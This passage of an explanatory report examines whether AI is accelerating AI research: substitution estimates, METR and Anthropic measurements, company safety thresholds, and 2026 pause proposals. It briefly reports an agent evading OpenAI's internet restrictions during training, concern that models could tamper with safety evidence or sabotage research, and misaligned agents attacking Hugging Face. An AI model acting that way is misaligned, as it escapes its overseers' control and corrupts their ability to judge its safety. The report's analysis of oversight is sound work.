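Redesigning the work can't remove every delay, such as the wait for results in a five-year survival trial. It can also create new work for people. Benjamin Jones mentions the economist Bronwyn Hall's account of particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. Even with bottlenecks, an explosion is possible if automation spreads as fast as it does in Davidson and colleagues' network model.

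### Chips as the scarce input

AI research might still be short of computing power even if it no longer needed people, because a million automated researchers might all have to share the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power, which measures how easily AI companies can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion without more chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off alone.

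One study used data on staff, wages and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. It measured how far companies shifted from people to computing as computing became relatively cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that people and computing were good substitutes.

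Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, which keep getting bigger, and not just a certain amount of computing. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

The two estimates conflict because, relative to wages, calculations became far cheaper while the rapid growth of the newest models made full-size experiments more expensive. Companies bought vastly more calculations per employee, as one would expect if computing could replace people. They also paid for the more expensive experiments, as one would expect if they could not do without them.

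A lot therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A company with a third as much computing for research as for training can run only a third of one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size reliably predict full-size results, it can run 333 of them. AI that was better than people at predicting large results from small ones would ease this bottleneck.

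Eth and Davidson expected better algorithms to help too, by reducing the compute each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms don't help, because they also make the newest model proportionally more powerful, so an experiment at the frontier still needs as much compute.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, although the second version requires measuring that number. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

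### Automating research or automating work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that this focus on research is misplaced. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy.

R&D is about 3% of the economy, by Benjamin Jones's figure, while pay for all kinds of work is around two-thirds, which gives their argument some initial support. Trammell and Korinek's finding about automated production is also consistent with it. Epoch's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of AI and growth, likewise links computing power and better algorithms to automation across the whole economy.

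Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research long before other jobs. Researchers handle equipment, work with other people and keep projects on course for months. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too. If so, AI would change offices and factories a great deal before PASTA appeared, and the world would get more warning.

But R&D's share of spending understates what it contributes, because many people can use the same idea. If one laboratory pays to find a better battery material, every battery maker may eventually benefit. AI research may also be an exception to the claim about timing, since most of it happens on computers and AI companies are trying hard to automate it first. Their agents already do much of the engineering but still handle failed approaches badly, roughly as one would expect if Erdil and Barnett were right about the skills research requires.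 This weakness does not show that those skills will arrive only when machines can also do everyone else's job.

### A thousandfold disagreement

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Cotra, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that thoughtful people disagree widely about how AI will affect economic growth, even after hearing one another's arguments. Some expect it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more.

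Cotra thinks the two sides rely on different periods of history. Those who expect little change look at the last 150 years, when growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% even as electricity, radio and computers arrived. They think new technology keeps growth from falling, and that AI will be the next example. Those who expect an explosion look at the acceleration in growth over the last 10,000 years, and expect the feedback between people and ideas to resume if machines can replace people.

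Each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake. The sceptics have heard many predictions of a revolution and think that neat stories about rapid change always leave out some source of delay. Their opponents think that people assume there will be bottlenecks without examining them. When these opponents examine a particular bottleneck, they may find a reason for growth to peak below 1,000%, but none for it to stay at 2%, or even 10%. Cotra, who says she is partial to the second side, thinks the sceptics therefore see little point in discussing the details of how AI might build robots.

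Some of the gap comes from people using the same words for different things. Cotra recalls a ten-person panel where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can. Seven or eight panelists thought it would probably arrive by 2030, but eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, some said that, in a sense, AGI was more or less here already.

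Economists also differ in which effects of AI they count. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, compare Daron Acemoglu with Charles Jones. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total output by at most 0.9% over ten years. He counts the tasks that AI might take over in ordinary production but leaves out any large change in science, which he considers unlikely within the decade. Jones had explored growth of 10% a year in a thought experiment that assumed AI speeds up the discovery of ideas. His later work on weak links brings him closer to Acemoglu, at least for the next few decades.

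The most extreme forecasts differ mainly over whether AI and robots will eventually do everything needed to make more AI and robots, including mining, building chip factories and repairing the machines. Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at all computer work in the early 2030s, and thinks it might be running this whole physical process within a year or two after that. Someone who expects people to remain necessary at even a few of the steps should forecast far slower growth. In Benjamin Jones's formula, if machines are 10,000 times as cost-effective as people and no task can stand in for another, two forecasters who disagree only about whether automation stops at 99% or reaches 100% will forecast gains that differ a hundredfold. Forecasts also depend heavily on how strict the bottlenecks are and whether machines will improve at the historical pace of the whole economy or of the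 computer industry.

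## The measured effect of AI on research output

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely, partly because there was little to measure until recently. Many researchers now use AI every day. Published figures for its effect range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, but they mostly measure different things.

Suppose a biologist uses AlphaFold to get a protein's shape in minutes, saving months of laboratory work on that task. If she then publishes four papers a year instead of two, the volume of her output has doubled, though the quality of the papers may have risen or fallen. Progress in her field is a separate measure, and might mean how soon patients get a better drug. Karnofsky's argument for PASTA depends on progress, the hardest of these to measure.

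### Time saved on a task

Experiments are the most reliable way to measure time saved. METR asked experienced programmers to list real tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a second round (METR 2026), returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

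METR thinks the true gain by late 2025 was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Programmers who expect AI to save them a lot of time on a task have little reason to risk having to do it by hand. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a programmer has three tasks that would each take an hour and a half by hand, or two hours with an agent. METR's original measure would count this as a slowdown, but if the agents work at the same time, she finishes all three in two hours instead of four and a half.

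Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people judging their own speed, and METR's first experiment showed that they can misjudge it badly. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. In May METR (2026) had already recommended that Anthropic change how it framed its surveys, question more people and offer finer-grained answer options. The unreliability of staff estimates also weakens Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, which used an earlier staff estimate of a fourfold gain.

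### More papers and more code

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and used the differences in wording to detect later abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first such paper, then compared the change in adopters' output with the change among similar scientists who had not adopted. Adopters' output rose by 36% in a collection covering mathematics, physics and computing, 53% in biology, and 60% in the social sciences, law and the humanities.

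The gains in output were largest, at 43–89%, for scientists with Asian names working in Asia, compared with 24–46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that the models mainly saved people time on writing in English, which doesn't speed up experiments.

Some of the increase may also come from the method. The study dates a scientist's adoption of AI from a paper that the detector flags, so every adopter has just finished a paper. A scientist in a productive spell for some other reason is more likely to produce a flagged paper, and the study could then attribute the whole spell to AI.

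*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examines AI as a research tool rather than a writing aid. The researchers trained a model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used older techniques, such as image recognition, although language models were also among the common methods.

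Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI may not account for the whole difference, because a scientist with a large grant and a well-run group may be more likely both to publish a lot and to try new tools. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. Kusumegi and colleagues used a better design, comparing the same people before and after adoption, and found a much smaller difference, though for a different use of AI.

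Studies of software have tracked the extra work to later stages. He and co-authors found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before. Downloads did not rise to match, so even if each release contains more, users do not seem to have found much more to use.

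The proportion of code that AI writes is an even less reliable guide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. But suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, and an AI adds 900 lines of small scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI's share is then 90%, though her original work has gone no faster. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this reason for guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

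### Whether the work is better

Kusumegi and colleagues also checked whether polished writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, then looked at whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same pattern.

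The reversal means that editors can no longer treat fluent, complicated prose as a sign of careful work, just as they receive more papers to judge. It doesn't establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The measure of quality is also rough, since many preprints from 2023 and 2024 had little time to reach a journal before the study ended in June 2024. The adopters' papers may have improved in one respect, because they cited more books and more recent, less famous work.

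The AI papers that Hao and colleagues identified received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, but collectively they covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured the width of the region that a batch of papers covered. The region was 4.63% narrower for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Researchers in a new field usually build on one another's work, but many of these groups seemed to be working separately on the same popular problem. AI use was concentrated in subjects with plenty of data.

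The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not the amount by which AI has narrowed science as a whole. AI papers were under 1% of the total, so they could hardly have had that large an effect. The finding would matter more if most research came to rely on AI and scientists kept choosing topics in the same way.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and to receive more citations in both the short and the long term. The benefits depend on how scientists use AI, and work that adapts it to the needs of a field does well on both measures. This is compatible with the narrowing, because each paper can be more original than average while the papers as a group cover fewer subjects. But in both studies the scientists who used AI had chosen to do so, and citations partly reflect fashion.

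### How much of the work AI does

AI companies often publish a different kind of figure, the share of their research that AI carries out. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

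By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the rise may be steep partly because of where the boundary between AL3 and AL4 lies. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to AL4. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work goes. A task that Claude leads might take as long as before, because the supervisor uses the time she saved to check the work.

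OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated research intern on logs of how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. To assess the results, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at real tasks between January and July, with tasks grouped by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but people still intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

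An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to a rescue, so the figure does not measure how much help the agents needed. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may have made the success rates look better. People probably have to step in more often on the multi-day tasks that an intern should also be able to do, since OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

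OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company had acquired much more computing power over the same period, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

### The pace of progress

There is very little evidence about AI's effect on the pace of science as a whole. AlphaFold's predictions became freely available in large numbers only in 2021, and a new drug usually takes ten years or more to reach patients, so it is too early to learn much about AlphaFold's effect from drug approvals.

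In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a company that had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams among 1,018 materials scientists. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper had attracted a lot of attention because it appeared to trace AI's effect from the laboratory to the market, which was evidence many people wanted. Outsiders could not check its data, and they can't check most AI companies' figures either.

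Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past progress in AI, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A field can therefore speed up because people had a good idea, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research.

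The most direct evidence that AI has affected the pace comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 it found no sustained doubling of that pace, according to a system card, the technical document a company publishes with a new model. The estimates have since risen. The table shows the speed-up in its models' capabilities relative to their earlier rate of improvement.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
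|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The METR figures come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's staff took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares progress since October 2025 with progress before then. It implies that Anthropic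 made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would be a very large effect for any research tool, but it is far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported for themselves.

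METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index covers well-defined tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The drop to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

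A more serious weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

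Outsiders would have had trouble reaching METR's conclusion from public data. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. METR's assessment is therefore the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up progress in a whole line of research, but it covers only one company, in a field where much of the work happens on computers.

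### Why faster tasks bring less progress

Part of the gap between a twelvefold gain and a 1.7-fold gain is probably exaggeration. But even an accurate twelvefold gain would produce a smaller overall gain if it applied to only some of the work. If AI made 44% of the work behind each advance 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. The unchanged work might include waiting for computers to finish an experiment or deciding what to try next.

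People also have to direct AI and check its work. Anthropic's study of its own workplace, published in October 2026, found that by August the agents employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. However, agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* At that rate, doubling an agent's speed would shorten a one-hour session by only about six minutes. The share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

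In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions would have taken more than half the working week, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). If people skip some of the reading, errors may spread into later work. The study was not an experiment, and Anthropic was growing fast at the time, so it cannot show how much of any change in output came from AI.

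Work that takes little effort also tends to be less valuable. If an experiment takes a week to set up, a researcher runs the one she thinks most promising. If an agent can set it up in an hour, she may run ten more that she would previously have rejected. This can be sensible, since one of them might succeed, but discoveries will seldom increase in proportion to the number of experiments.

### What would show faster progress

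*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how far AI research has been automated and the effects of that automation. Several would help separate quantities that current figures combine.

They suggest measuring time and performance with experiments that give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If the mixed teams do best, people are still contributing something. Software could also record how researchers divide their days, which would show whether time saved on coding goes into new ideas or into checking. To measure quality, companies could count how many past AI-generated analyses and pieces of code turned out to be faulty, and compare those that people had reviewed closely with those they hadn't.

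The most useful of their measures of progress is the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test. Suppose this amount used to fall to a third of its level each year. If the pace of progress doubled, it would fall to a ninth, because two years' improvement would happen in one. A company could not produce this result just by running more agents or writing more code, but it could by training on material similar to the test, so the test would have to be new and private.

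A faster fall could also occur because the company had doubled its staff or the number of its experiments, so it would not prove that research had become more productive. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track the number and seniority of their researchers, how they divide their computing power, and how their spending on computing compares with their spending on staff. One could then compare the extra progress with the extra effort, including work done by AI systems. Companies have only begun to publish such data. Anthropic, for instance, has disclosed that about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety work in one week of July.

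No single measure would be enough. The share of spending on computing, for example, could rise because AI was replacing people or because chips had become more expensive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also criticises the proposal for giving no clear point at which automation becomes excessive, and adds that a review of past errors is a lagging indicator. Most of these measures would still improve on the present evidence, which depends almost entirely on what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

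In other sciences, researchers would have to track results after publication. A materials laboratory could record how many of its new compounds other laboratories managed to make, and how many ended up in a product. Drug developers could compare how long AI-designed and conventional drugs take to reach each stage of testing, and how many succeed. Counting discoveries may be enough in fields where results are quick to verify. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such counts need some weighting for importance, or several hundred minor theorems could be mistaken for a major advance in mathematics.

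## Rules triggered by the ability to automate AI research

Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions if AI roughly doubles the pace of the company's progress, which gives Anthropic a practical reason to measure that pace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. All three companies list abilities that would make a model more dangerous and the precautions each ability should trigger. Most of these abilities could directly harm people, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Automating AI research is different, because inventing a better training method doesn't in itself harm anyone.

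Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the ability to automate AI research because faster research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. If a company assesses its models every six months and progress becomes five times as fast, two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate will happen between assessments. Staff will also have a fifth of the time to fix any fault before a much more capable model has it too.

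Research can also speed up out of public view, because a company can use a new model for AI research as soon as its training ends and never release it. Rules that apply only before a release would not cover that model. Anthropic also worries that a model used widely inside an AI company could influence how the company trains later models and tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe.

### What the thresholds measure

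Anthropic's threshold for "automated R&D" covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, which brings it close to PASTA. For now, the company tests only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and finds their ability easier to assess.

| Company and level | What AI has to do | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and monitor all critical AI development, test models' behaviour, pursue ambitious security research and publish risk reports |
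| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Reduce the risks sufficiently before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Have safeguards during development, even with no plan to release the model |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Tighten security |
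| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Tighten security further |

OpenAI's levels come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind also reviews the safety case before using a model with advanced research abilities on a large scale within the company.

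Under Anthropic's definition, doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, a company trains with three times as much computing each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as useful, so effective computing grows ninefold a year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If computing still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the old rate. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic research to double the overall pace. If researchers get in one another's way as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, that would take more than four times the research effort.

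A doubling counts only if it is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the new pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without that help.

Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define. The July version excludes cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If a company could no longer buy chips as quickly, and its progress would have halved in speed without AI, Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, because the pace would have stayed the same and there would be little reason to expect it to rise. That makes sense in a rule about runaway progress, but the company's staff might understand much less of their own research than before. Anthropic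 would then have to rely on its test of whether AI could replace the research staff, or on a separate threshold for models that could carry out serious sabotage.

None of the three companies appears to have declared that it has reached its threshold for AI research, but Anthropic looks close. Anthropic's latest estimate and METR's both put the company's pace at somewhat less than twice the earlier rate.

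OpenAI's automated research intern sounds rather like the assistant in the company's definition of High. But OpenAI's agents still often need help on longer tasks, so it could reasonably argue that they fall short of a good mid-career engineer.

### A narrower promise to pause

When Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

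In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, which is much stricter. Under the standard for the industry, once a developer's models can automate research, it should make a strong case that neither a state-backed thief nor its own chief executive could easily use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Since AI might have done much of the research behind this case, people would also have to consider whether it had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone.

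It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can show that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as strong. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind.

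That gap covers many real situations. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, but the change leaves Anthropic with a firm promise mainly where it would lose the least by waiting.

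Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded, however, that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still choose to pause in other circumstances.

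### What the law adds

GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws that build on these voluntary policies.

SB 53 clearly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. But the law sets no threshold for automated research. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and the state can penalise it for breaking its published promises. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

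The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for serious risks. Under the code, developers should also assess a model throughout its development. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, so a model used only inside the company may fall outside it.

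OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws on such laws, covers severe harm from developing, storing and using models as well as from deploying them. Anthropic has a document, separate from its main policy, that describes how it complies with SB 53. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that companies can write one document for the law and another that they actually mean.

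### Proposals to slow the loop

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

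Amodei did not think a slowdown made sense in 2023, because models could not yet deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in more informative ways, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

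Others were making related proposals. Employees of AI companies wrote an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of its rival Anthropic co-wrote a September paper on steering automated AI research with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research.

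The speed limit targets the condition Ord identified for a runaway explosion, that each generation of AI takes less time to build than the last. If each new model needs its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, even if the rest of the work takes no time, and a 14-day wait allows about 26. Progress could still be very fast, since four generations that each doubled capability would multiply it by 16 in a year, but the time between generations could not keep shrinking.

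At today's pace, the 14-day rule would make little difference. If a generation takes four months, the wait adds at most 12%, and probably less because people and older models can keep working. Two weeks is also very little time to study a new model.

Both versions depend on what counts as a new model. A company that improved one model slightly every week might never have an obvious point from which to start counting time. The exemption for safety research is also hard to define, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it better at research too.

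### Objections from opposite sides

The American and Chinese governments both resisted Amodei's September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

Each side can therefore cite the other as a reason to keep going. Amodei responds that the United States can slow down if it also protects its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models. These would make slowing down safer for American companies, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

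Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a release without a common rule, but it may still be able to use the model for research internally, and other companies need not delay theirs.

Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them would help prevent misuse by customers, but would do very little about a model helping to build its successor.

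Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan relies on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing rules that keep out competitors. Rules limited to the most powerful models would spare most small companies, but might still make it harder for them to grow large.

Others think the proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build superintelligent AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why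 he believes it can or how he would find out he was wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

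Anthropic has moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move people to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models.

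As of 30 November, Anthropic's pause was still in force but only partial. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing leading models after September, saying they meant to slow down rather than stop.

No company attributed these pauses to its threshold for AI research. OpenAI paused after its agents misbehaved and as its models became better at hacking, and Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The pauses show that companies can slow down when their leaders choose to, but they are no evidence that a threshold would make a reluctant company slow down.

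### Whether a threshold can work

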